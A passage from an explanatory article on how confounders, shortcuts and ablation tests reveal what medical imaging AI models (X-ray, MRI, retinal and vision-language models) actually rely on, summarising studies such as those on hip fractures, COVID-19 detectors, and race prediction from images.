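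Stratification can also show which patients a model fails. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflects the easier group, because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

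Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet. But doctors may be more likely to drain a large collapse than a small one, and a large collapse is easier to see, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 does not measure how much the model relied on drains.

### Matching and resampling patients

Stratifying by many variables leaves very few patients in some groups. Matching avoids this by pairing each patient who has the disease with a similar patient who does not. Resampling balances whole groups instead, by discarding patients until the confounder no longer predicts the label. In the two-hospital example, an investigator could keep 20 sick and 20 healthy patients from hospital A, and 10 of each from hospital B. The model that recognises only the hospital then gets a pooled AUC of 0.50, but the test set shrinks from 200 patients to 60.

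Badgeley and colleagues used matching to find out what their hip fracture model relied on. They took the 207 test X-rays with fractures and chose a similar number without, matching on more variables each time:

| How the researchers chose X-rays without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on BMI, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
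| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex, which may be all a study with fewer records can do, would have revealed almost no sign of a problem.

The model's design made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the network's output to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The model also had only 572 X-rays with fractures to learn from, so it may have had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like. Its failure therefore does not mean that other fracture models work the same way.

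The team checked this by applying the same kind of test to an earlier hip fracture model from Adelaide, by Gale and colleagues. That model's AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. Its developers had cropped the images to the hip joint and kept them at a much higher resolution. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, but a model that relied on the recorded variables should have lost some accuracy with matched controls.

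Resampling the training data can show whether a confounder changes what a model learns. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent, varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals, and trained a new network on each set. The column for the hospital alone is calculated from the pneumonia rates, as in the two-hospital example.

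| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | Hospital alone | Network on the same two hospitals | Network on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new patients from the same hospitals, but they did worse than the balanced network on X-rays from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used differences between the hospitals to predict pneumonia, because the researchers deliberately changed the confounder while holding the overall disease rate constant. The size of the loss in Indiana is much less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each AUC in the last column could be off by almost 0.1.

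Researchers also resample data to explain performance gaps between patient groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection on CheXpert, where the share of patients with chest drains also differs by sex. The gap was statistically significant in the original data (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the data by chest drain (p > 0.1). Drains therefore seem to explain much of the gap, though a small difference could remain undetected. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) balances its test in advance by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels.

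Matching patients can remove the image feature that explains an unexpected capability. If a model that predicts race failed after researchers matched patients by scanner, the capability would look like an artefact. If it failed after they matched patients by bone thickness, that would mean the model had been using real anatomy. Investigators therefore need to decide before matching whether each variable is a nuisance or a possible explanation.

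### Holding out whole hospitals

A model cannot benefit from a hospital's disease rate if its training data included nothing from that hospital. Researchers can therefore remove this advantage by testing the model on hospitals left out of training, even within a single dataset if several hospitals contributed to it. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) did this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that includes more than 20,000 microscope slides of tumours.

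Hospitals prepare, stain and scan their slides differently. Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide, and the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. Predictions from patient and tumour characteristics alone averaged 0.623, so the networks were probably relying mainly on how the slides looked. They could still identify the hospital after software had standardised the stain colours, with average AUCs above 0.85 for every version the team tried.

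A network can pick up these differences without medical training. *Biased data, biased AI* took features from a network trained on pictures of non-medical objects and used them to identify which of more than 140 institutions had contributed each of 8,579 slides from the same collection. The answer was right 70 percent of the time. With features from a network trained to classify cancers on this collection, it was right more than 86 percent of the time.

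To see how much the hospital signature inflates other results, Howard and colleagues trained models to predict 58 characteristics, such as tumour stage and gene mutations, and tested each in two ways. Both times, they divided the data into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third. In the standard test, slides from the same hospital can appear in both the training and the test data. In the stricter test, all the slides from a hospital stay in the same part, and an optimisation program groups the hospitals so that each part has a similar share of patients with the characteristic.

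The stricter test lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics that models seemed able to predict under the standard test, 20 were no longer detectable. Slide preparation may not explain all of the loss, since patients also differ between hospitals and a model may have learned a real sign of disease that is common at only some of them. Even so, anyone who used only the standard test would have reported 20 capabilities without good evidence that they would carry over to another hospital.

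#### When each source supplies only one label

Holding out data is especially important when the confounder and the label match perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that many developers of COVID-19 detectors had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Stratifying such data by source doesn't work, because every patient in a group has the same label and the AUC can't be computed. Matching fails too, because no source has both positive and negative patients to compare.

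DeGrave and colleagues recreated the situation with 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, hoping that sources from a single region would be more alike. Models trained on each dataset had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset.

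The team considered two other explanations for the drop in performance. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler ones did no better. The positive labels also differed slightly in meaning between collections, because the Spanish collection included patients who had tested positive but might have normal-looking lungs. Counting only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap, so source-specific shortcuts remained the best explanation.

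The AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may also overstate how well the models detect COVID-19 itself. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either could be correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much these shortcuts contributed to performance at new hospitals. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases, which would make stratification and matching possible again.

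### Confounders that nobody recorded

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that stratifying patients by recorded attributes misses differences in the image signal that aren't in clinical records. Matching patients on those attributes has the same limit. Testing on hospitals excluded from training reveals such a confounder only if its link with the label is different at those hospitals.

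One remedy is to look for groups that the records do not mention. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. Only 17 percent of the images in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, against 84 percent in the low-error one. A researcher who had never thought about drains could have discovered the problem by looking at the two clusters. The method worked less well on upper-limb X-rays, where it failed to separate groups that the radiologist already knew about. It can find a group only if the model's features separate it from the others.

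Another approach is to build detectors for specific shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested several collections of COVID-19 X-rays with classifiers that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the collection contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Any of these collections could still contain shortcuts for which nobody has built a detector.

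### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

A negative control can reveal confounding without a list of possible confounders. The researcher keeps the images and the training method but replaces the label with one that the image cannot plausibly show. If the model still predicts the label, some confounder, recorded or not, must link it to the image.

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling ran such a test in 2024 with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease. They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The dataset had more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. No one expects eating beans to change how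 a knee looks on an X-ray, and the researchers concluded that the results were neither a medical discovery nor chance.

ZME Science reports that networks could identify the clinic from the X-rays with 98.2 percent accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7 percent and race with 92.1 percent. They could also tell which year an X-ray was taken. An earlier study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), found that patients' demographics and outcomes varied substantially between clinics.

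Differences between clinics would be enough to produce a result like the one for beans. In the two-hospital example, suppose 60 of the 100 patients at hospital A avoid beans, but only 30 of the 100 at hospital B. A model that recognises only the hospital would then predict bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.65.

Hill and colleagues tried to remove the influence of factors such as the clinic and the X-ray equipment. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* says this was only marginally successful, because the models learned other hidden patterns instead. This would be expected if several confounders carry overlapping information, so any study that controls for one variable at a time may fail to rule out the others.

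An indirect prediction can rely on the patient's anatomy rather than on artefacts of the equipment. Sex is visible in a knee X-ray, so if men and women differ in how often they avoid beer, a network could predict beer avoidance fairly well from anatomy. The control therefore shows that a model can predict a trait without any direct sign of it in the image, but not whether the prediction depends on the clinic, the scanner or the patient's body.

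How well a model predicts a control label depends on how closely that label is tied to the confounders, so 0.73 is not a general threshold that other capabilities have to beat. A label spread evenly across clinics, scanners and types of patient would give an AUC near 0.50 even if those variables badly distorted the result of interest. A good control therefore has to be about as unevenly distributed across them as the trait under study. For race in the knee X-rays, the control would be a trait that has no plausible effect on the knee but varies as much between clinics as race does. Differences between clinics could account for most of a network's ability to predict race if it predicted the control trait nearly as well, but probably not if it did much worse.

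## What does removing a region of the image prove?

Confounder analysis can show that a hospital or scanner might explain a model's accuracy, but not which part of the image the model uses. To find that part, researchers mask a region of the image (also called occlusion), usually by painting it black, or crop the image to a smaller rectangle. Removing a region tests whether it is necessary for the model's accuracy, and keeping only that region tests whether it is sufficient.

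A region can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B:

| Where the information is | Performance without A | Performance with only A |
|---|---|---|
| Only in A | falls | holds |
| In both A and B | holds | holds |
| Only in B | holds | falls |
| In the comparison of A with B | falls | falls |

An enlarged heart fits the last row because doctors compare the heart's width on an X-ray with the chest's width, so neither measurement is enough alone. Race in chest X-rays is closer to the second row, since no single square in Gichoya and colleagues' grid was necessary but any one of the top squares was almost sufficient. An investigator who only removed squares might have concluded that none of them mattered.

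### Race in heart scans

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, ran both tests on heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They chose 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched by age and sex, and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. They then trained new networks on altered images, and another on only experts' hand-drawn outlines of the heart chambers and muscle. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

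| What the network saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.959 |
| Image with the heart blurred | 0.913 |
| Image cropped to the heart | 0.554 |
| Expert outlines of the heart | 0.742 |

The heart is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of this capability, so the information must be mainly in the surrounding tissue or background. Hearts may still contain more information about race than the network used to reach an accuracy of 0.554, since the outlines alone gave 0.742 and a cropped scan still shows the heart's shape. The outlines may have given higher accuracy because they also showed the heart's position in the frame, which cropping conceals. The network may also have been unable to learn to extract the shape from the scans of a few hundred people.

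Knowing that the information is outside the heart does not reveal what it is. Lee and colleagues suggest fat under the skin, which is plausible because the Black participants had a higher average BMI (28.6 against 26.9). That difference is too small to explain the result by itself. If BMI follows a bell curve in each group, BMI alone would predict race with an AUC of only about 0.60. However, where fat sits in the body could contain much more information than BMI does.

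The area outside the heart also contains imaging artefacts, such as faint echoes of the skin. In a preprint of the study, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) report that the White participants were scanned in earlier years on average, and that artefacts may have changed over time. Models that outline the heart also differ in accuracy between Black and White people, and matching participants by scan year did not change that difference. The preprint doesn't describe this check for the network that predicts race, so scan date could still have contributed to that network's predictions.

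### Testing a finished model or training a new one

Lee and colleagues' experiment is a retrained ablation, so it shows what information a network can find in the altered images, not what a finished model relies on. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) reports both retrained and test-time ablations, and shows how much their results can differ.

They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and prepared five versions of each:

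1. the full image
2. the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
3. the image with a rectangle around both lungs blacked out
4. only the lungs, cut out along their outline
5. only the rectangle around the lungs

The team trained networks on each version and tested each network on all five versions. The labels were five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

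For effusion, the networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 on X-rays without lungs and 0.47 on X-rays with only lungs. When training and test images had the same kind of mask, however, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions, including the one that showed only lungs. The lung-only images therefore contained useful information, but the networks trained on full images could not use it in that form.

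The AUC of 0.86 without the lungs is therefore stronger evidence than the fall to 0.47. The fall could mean that the model needed the missing parts or that the black background disrupted its predictions, whereas the 0.86 shows that something in the altered images still predicted effusion. Success is also more informative than failure in a retrained ablation, because it shows that the remaining image contains usable information, and a new network may fail only because it had too few training examples.

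If a network succeeds with the lungs blacked out, that does not prove it relied on a shortcut, because signs of disease can remain visible outside the lungs. Fluid collects around the lungs, so some of it may be outside their outline. The networks trained on full images had an AUC of 0.47 when given the lungs alone and 0.91 when given the whole rectangle around them, which fits this explanation. An enlarged heart also stays visible when only the lungs are black, because the heart is between them.

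Blacking out the whole rectangle also removes the heart and most of the fluid. Networks trained on what remained, mainly the shoulders, neck, upper abdomen and edges of the image, still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Those areas probably don't show pneumonia directly, but they could show medical devices, the patient's build or the way staff took the X-ray, all of which can be linked to illness.

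#### What a radiology resident could see

Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 test images, three for each combination of condition and mask. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible. The networks were therefore using information that the resident could not recognise.

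The comparison is suggestive but imprecise. Only one resident read the images, and the team chose them by the networks' scores, taking one high-scoring, one middle-scoring and one low-scoring image for each combination. The resident also struggled with some of the complete X-rays, partly because nobody had said whether the beam entered from the front or the back.

#### Testing the masked models elsewhere

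If the networks trained on images with the lungs removed had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest, they should fail on X-rays from another source. Sourget and colleagues tested them on 22,004 images from the NIH collection, where their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images.

However, the NIH images in this test were not masked, so for the networks trained on masked images, the test images differed from the training images in both hospital and masking. Networks trained only on the lungs also did poorly, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60 when the mask followed the lung outline. Masking the NIH images in the same way as the training images would separate the effects of these two differences.

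### When the mask reveals the answer

A mask can add information as well as remove it. If software blacks out the lungs along their outline, the hole still shows their size and shape. If the software stops at the edge of a patch of fluid, the hole also shows the fluid's shape. A model could then diagnose the disease from the outline of the removed region.

Sourget and colleagues found evidence of this problem in photographs of the retina. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 images. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare the size of the hollow in the disc's centre with that of the whole disc. The disc's size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

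| Part of the photograph shown | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Disc only, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, removed along its outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

Performance is near chance without the disc and better with it, which is consistent with a model that uses the disc to detect glaucoma. But the exact outline gave a much higher AUC than the rectangle, although the rectangle contains the whole disc. The team then enlarged the masks of the test images for one class only, either the healthy eyes or the ones with glaucoma. For the network trained on cut-out discs, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. The hollow in the disc had not changed, so the network was responding to the size of the opening or to the ring of retina it newly exposed.

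A rectangle hides the outline but not the size, because a larger disc needs a larger rectangle. Cropping to the rectangle and enlarging it to fill the frame hides the size too, but changes the scale. A disc 60 pixels wide and another 90 pixels wide can both become 224 pixels wide, but the smaller one is magnified 3.7 times and the larger one 2.5 times. The smaller one may therefore look blurrier, which could be an indirect clue to its original size. The change of scale can also remove a real sign of disease, because cropping X-rays tightly to the heart and enlarging them would make every heart look equally big.

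Lee and colleagues avoided this by cropping every scan to the size of the largest heart in the dataset. That keeps the scale constant but leaves more surrounding tissue in the frame for smaller hearts. They give this tissue as one possible reason why cropping reduced the racial gap in heart outlining without closing it. No kind of mask avoids every problem, so a result is more convincing if it holds for an outline, a rectangle and a crop of constant size.

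### Diagnosing COVID-19 without the lungs

DeGrave and colleagues showed how badly COVID-19 detectors can generalise when their positive and negative X-rays come from different sources. Maguolo and Nanni had already exposed the problem more simply in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), by blacking out the centre of every image.

They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the middle with a black square up to 300 pixels wide. The largest square hides about 69 percent of a square image and most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older standard network, to identify which of four collections an image came from. In a second experiment, they trained it to separate COVID-19 images from the rest and took the negative test images from a collection not used in training.

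| Collection compared with the COVID-19 images | AUC for identifying the source, centre hidden | AUC for COVID-19, collection not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Kaggle, children's X-rays | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The middle column measures how well the network recognizes which collection an image came from, not whether the image shows disease. In many published studies, the two tasks were the same because every positive image came from a single collection. Maguolo and Nanni cite a detector with 98 percent accuracy whose developers had combined 50 COVID-19 images with 50 healthy ones from the children's collection. A network could have separated those two groups almost perfectly using the image borders or signs that a patient was a child.

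The 0.36 in the last column is worse than guessing. The children's X-rays looked unlike the negative images in the training data, so the network tended to label them as COVID-19.

Maguolo and Nanni recommend that anyone using the COVID-19 collection also report how well a model can recognise the source of an image, to show how much the lungs contribute. This baseline takes little work and would have cast doubt on many results. However, it cannot show that a particular detector used the borders, because a network that sees the whole image may learn something else. Subtracting the baseline's AUC from the detector's also doesn't give the contribution of the lungs, since the same information may be present both inside and outside them.

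One possible remedy is to keep only the lungs. In *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020) trained a network on more than 79,500 X-rays from several sources to separate COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy controls. When an automatic step first isolated the lungs, the network was 91.5 percent accurate. They describe this as the worst but most explainable of their three experiments.

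Removing everything but the lungs from an X-ray rules out shortcuts found only in the background, such as a text marker in the corner. The network can still use differences in contrast, sharpness or processing that affect the whole image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

### Adding a mark to the same lesion

An investigator who suspects a particular mark can compare images of the same patient with and without it. Winkler and colleagues did this for surgical skin markings in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe, using magnified photographs of skin lesions, some with markings in gentian violet, a purple ink.

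According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the markings raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles and significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly classified as harmless.

This is a test-time experiment, but it has an advantage over covering a region with a black square. Doctors do photograph skin with ink on it, so the network could be given images like these in practice. Each lesion also serves as its own control, which rules out differences between patients as the cause. The experiment shows that ink changes the diagnosis, but not why. A likely reason is that doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, so ink and melanoma would appear together in the training images.

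### Vision-language models and missing images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, and answers in words. It can answer correctly without using the image, by relying on the wording of the question or on how common a disease is. The simplest way to check for this is to withhold the image.

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on Japanese licensing exams for the health professions, with and without the images. Models built for medicine kept many of their correct answers without the images. Proprietary models gained more from the images, but the gain ranged from 5.7 percentage points on the physicians' exam to 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam. The benefit of an image evidently depends on the questions as much as on the model.

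*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, for every combination of model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was higher than the additional accuracy that images provided. But this comparison doesn't account for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that guesses without the image scores 25 percent. If the image raises its score to 49 percent, the 24-point gain is still smaller than the score without the image, even though all the improvement over guessing came from the image. On yes-or-no questions, guessing scores 50 percent, so the image can never add more than the model scored by guessing.

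A model's score also depends on the mix of correct answers in the test set. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model only the text of questions about chest X-rays. It scored 91.8 percent on a set in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. On another set, with slightly more absent findings than present ones, it scored 46.4 percent. It scored 55.3 percent across all the questions, still higher than two models that received the X-rays.

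What replaces the image also affects the result. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, kept 64 percent of its correct answers when it received no image. When it received random noise or a photograph of a cat, it answered "no" to every question about a finding, so it kept only its correct "no" answers. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided such odd inputs by swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label. After this swap, the four systems that used the image changed only 48 to 60 percent of their correct answers. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) applies a similar idea to training by pairing images with real lookalikes that have a different label.

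#### Covering the finding

Withholding the whole image cannot show whether an answer depends on the part that matters. For 452 questions about findings that were present, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out a region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. As a control, they blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed:

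| Model | Marked region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Covering an irrelevant region had nearly the same effect as covering the marked one. Without that control, someone might conclude that Qwen3-VL-32B used the marked region in 17.5 percent of cases.

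The image-only classifier had the most stable answers, although it received no text to rely on instead of the image. It was also the most accurate system on questions that required the X-ray. A model can therefore keep its answer after the finding is covered and still be using the image, perhaps through signs of illness elsewhere in the chest. Some of the stability may also come from a tendency to answer yes, which this classifier did for 77 percent of the questions even when the image was random noise. In addition, some findings had several marked regions, and the researchers covered only one at a time, which left the others visible.

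*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that write whole radiology reports. Its benchmark uses chest X-rays with a box around each finding and distinguishes two failures. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after a mask has covered it. In a contextual shortcut, masking the other findings nearby causes the model to miss a finding that is still fully visible. Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that those with the best reports did not necessarily rely most on the right regions.

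Contextual shortcuts are the harder of the two to interpret because diseases occur together, and a radiologist who sees an enlarged heart may reasonably look more carefully for fluid. Masking parts of the image with black boxes could itself also cause some of the loss of performance.

#### Erasing the finding

Painting over a lesion with realistic tissue makes the altered image look less strange. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to paint over 219 lesions in X-rays, MRI and CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of the bowel. For each lesion, they also made a control image by painting over an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. They calculated the share of lesion-erased images on which a model no longer reports the finding, minus the same share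 for the control images. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or responds only to signs of editing.

Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right on 83 to 89 percent of the images that showed a lesion. They still reported the finding on 41 to 62 percent of the images with the lesion erased, and they scored between 0.27 and 0.47 on the measure. When the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, none of the models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. A test that only withheld the image would have found no problem with these models.

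Some of the erasures were incomplete. Two specialists examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images in their set had been altered, and they still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the nine models together still reported the finding 43 percent of the time. Leftover traces of the lesion explain some of why the models keep reporting it after erasure, but probably not all. However, 20 images is a small sample, and more radiologists have yet to finish reading the images.

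Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control images. On 90.4 percent of erased images, it no longer reported the finding, but it also missed the finding on 14.6 percent of control images, for a score of 0.76. The team then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from bowel examinations, each pair containing one frame with a polyp and one without. It scored 0.24, the same as the model it was built from, and two of the commercial models did clearly better. Training on erased lesions had helped the model pass the erasure test but had not improved its ability to distinguish real frames with polyps from those without.

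## What can a model still read when visible structure is gone?

Masking a region leaves the rest of the anatomy in place. Frequency filtering made some X-rays unrecognisable to radiologists, but it did not move the waves that remained. A more drastic ablation discards the arrangement of the pixels and keeps only simple statistics, such as how many pixels are dark. If a model can still predict race from those statistics, at least part of its ability does not depend on the outline or position of anything in the image.

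### Counting grey values

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tried this with 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from hospitals in Indiana, Atlanta and Minnesota and from MIMIC-CXR. They reduced each X-ray to a list of percentages:

1. They stored the image with grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
2. They counted the pixels at each value.
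3. They dropped the count for 0, because pure black often comes from later processing, such as rotating the image.
4. They converted the other 255 counts to percentages, so that large and small images were comparable.

Shuffling the pixels of an X-ray would not change the share of pixels at each intensity. For example, the rows 10, 10, 200, 200 and 10, 200, 10, 200 both have half their pixels at 10 and half at 200.

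The team then trained classifiers on the lists. The best one, which combined many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.77 for separating Black patients from all others. A network given complete images from a subset of the Atlanta X-rays reached 0.99.

The decision trees' AUC of 0.77 may be a mistake. Their reported accuracy is 68.5 percent, but always predicting "not Black" would be right about 75 percent of the time, because only about a quarter of the X-rays show Black patients. A neural network trained on the same lists had almost the same two numbers in reverse, with an accuracy of 77.0 percent and an AUC of 0.684. If the decision trees' numbers were swapped by mistake, their AUC was really 0.685. The published figures are still possible, though, since a model that predicts "Black" too often can rank patients well and have a low accuracy.

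Pooling the hospitals probably also helped. The best tree-based models did worse within each source:

| Source of the X-rays | AUC for Black patients against all others |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.60 |
| Indiana | 0.63 |
| Atlanta | 0.69 |
| Minnesota | 0.73 |
| All together | 0.77 |

Black patients account for 18 percent of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 40 percent of the images from the other sources. A model that could tell only whether an X-ray came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore predict race with an AUC of about 0.63 on the pooled data. Grey values may well reveal the source, because they depend on how each hospital processes its images. The results within single sources are a better guide to how much grey values reveal about race, though the Indiana and Atlanta data each combine several sets of images.

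#### Holding the scanner settings constant

To test whether acquisition parameters explained the result, Burns and colleagues took Atlanta X-rays from a single scanner model and restricted the tube voltage, the exposure or both. These are the AUCs of neural networks trained on the lists and on full images:

| X-rays included | Grey values, Black against all others | Grey values, Black against White | Full image, either task |
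|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner model | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Same voltage (120 kV) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Similar exposure (1–4 mAs) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Same voltage and similar exposure | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Both, and only male inpatients aged 60 to 80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | not reported |

The AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing. Removing a signal should bring the AUC to about 0.5, not well below it, so the result doesn't establish that voltage and exposure together produced the whole signal. Burns and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset, but that doesn't explain a value well below 0.5 either.

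An error in coding the labels is more likely. In the same set of experiments, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.75 without restrictions and 0.25 with similar exposure, which is exactly what 0.75 becomes when the labels are reversed. Reversing the 0.40 gives 0.60, close to the 0.62 for Black against White patients under the same restrictions. The strictest selection also gave AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69, so these settings do not explain the information in the grey values.

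They explain even less of a network's performance on the full image, since its AUC stayed at 0.99 throughout. That is stronger evidence than Gichoya and colleagues' equipment tests, but it still does not account for differences in positioning, department and later processing.

#### What grey values contain

Grey values carry some information about race, but they also reflect anatomy. Large lungs add dark pixels, and thick soft tissue changes the balance of greys. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that body build still affects the pixel counts. Within each of four BMI groups, their neural networks separated Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65, about the same as for all the Atlanta patients. BMI therefore isn't the main explanation, though the distribution of fat and muscle could be.

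On average, Black patients' X-rays had more pixels in a dark range that includes skin, muscle and parts of the lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone, which runs against the simplest bone-density theory. But tissues overlap on an X-ray, so a grey value can't be matched to a single tissue. The conversion also divided every pixel's value by the brightest one in the image, so a small bright object can change the values of all the other pixels. For example, if the brightest tissue has a value of 200, it becomes 255, but if the image also contains a metal marker at 250, the same tissue becomes 204.

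Most of the capability remains unexplained. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as the earlier estimate for weak signals, reaching an AUC of 0.99 would take about 28 independent signals with an AUC of 0.67 each, or 10 with an AUC of 0.77. Burns and colleagues also point out that the experiment does not show that a network trained on full images uses the overall mix of greys at all.

### Keeping only the blood vessels

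*Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made the opposite reduction, keeping shapes and discarding shades. It used 4,095 retinal photographs of 94 Black and 151 White premature babies. Doctors had taken the photographs to screen for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, but none of the babies in the study had abnormal vessels.

A network predicted babies' race from colour photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.999. The task is easy because the back of the eye tends to be darker in Black babies. Developers of screening software often convert such photographs into maps of the blood vessels, partly because they believe this removes pigmentation, a belief that Coyner and colleagues tested.

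The team made the maps with a U-Net, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a main artery or vein, on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 255 (certainty). They then removed information from the maps in three ways. Thresholding erased every pixel below a chosen value. Binarising turned all the remaining pixels white, which removed differences in brightness. Skeletonising thinned each vessel to a line one pixel wide, which removed differences in width.

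The team trained a new network on each version. The table gives the AUCs for single images:

| Pixels kept | Thresholded only | Also binarised | Also skeletonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 50 and above | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 200 and above | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
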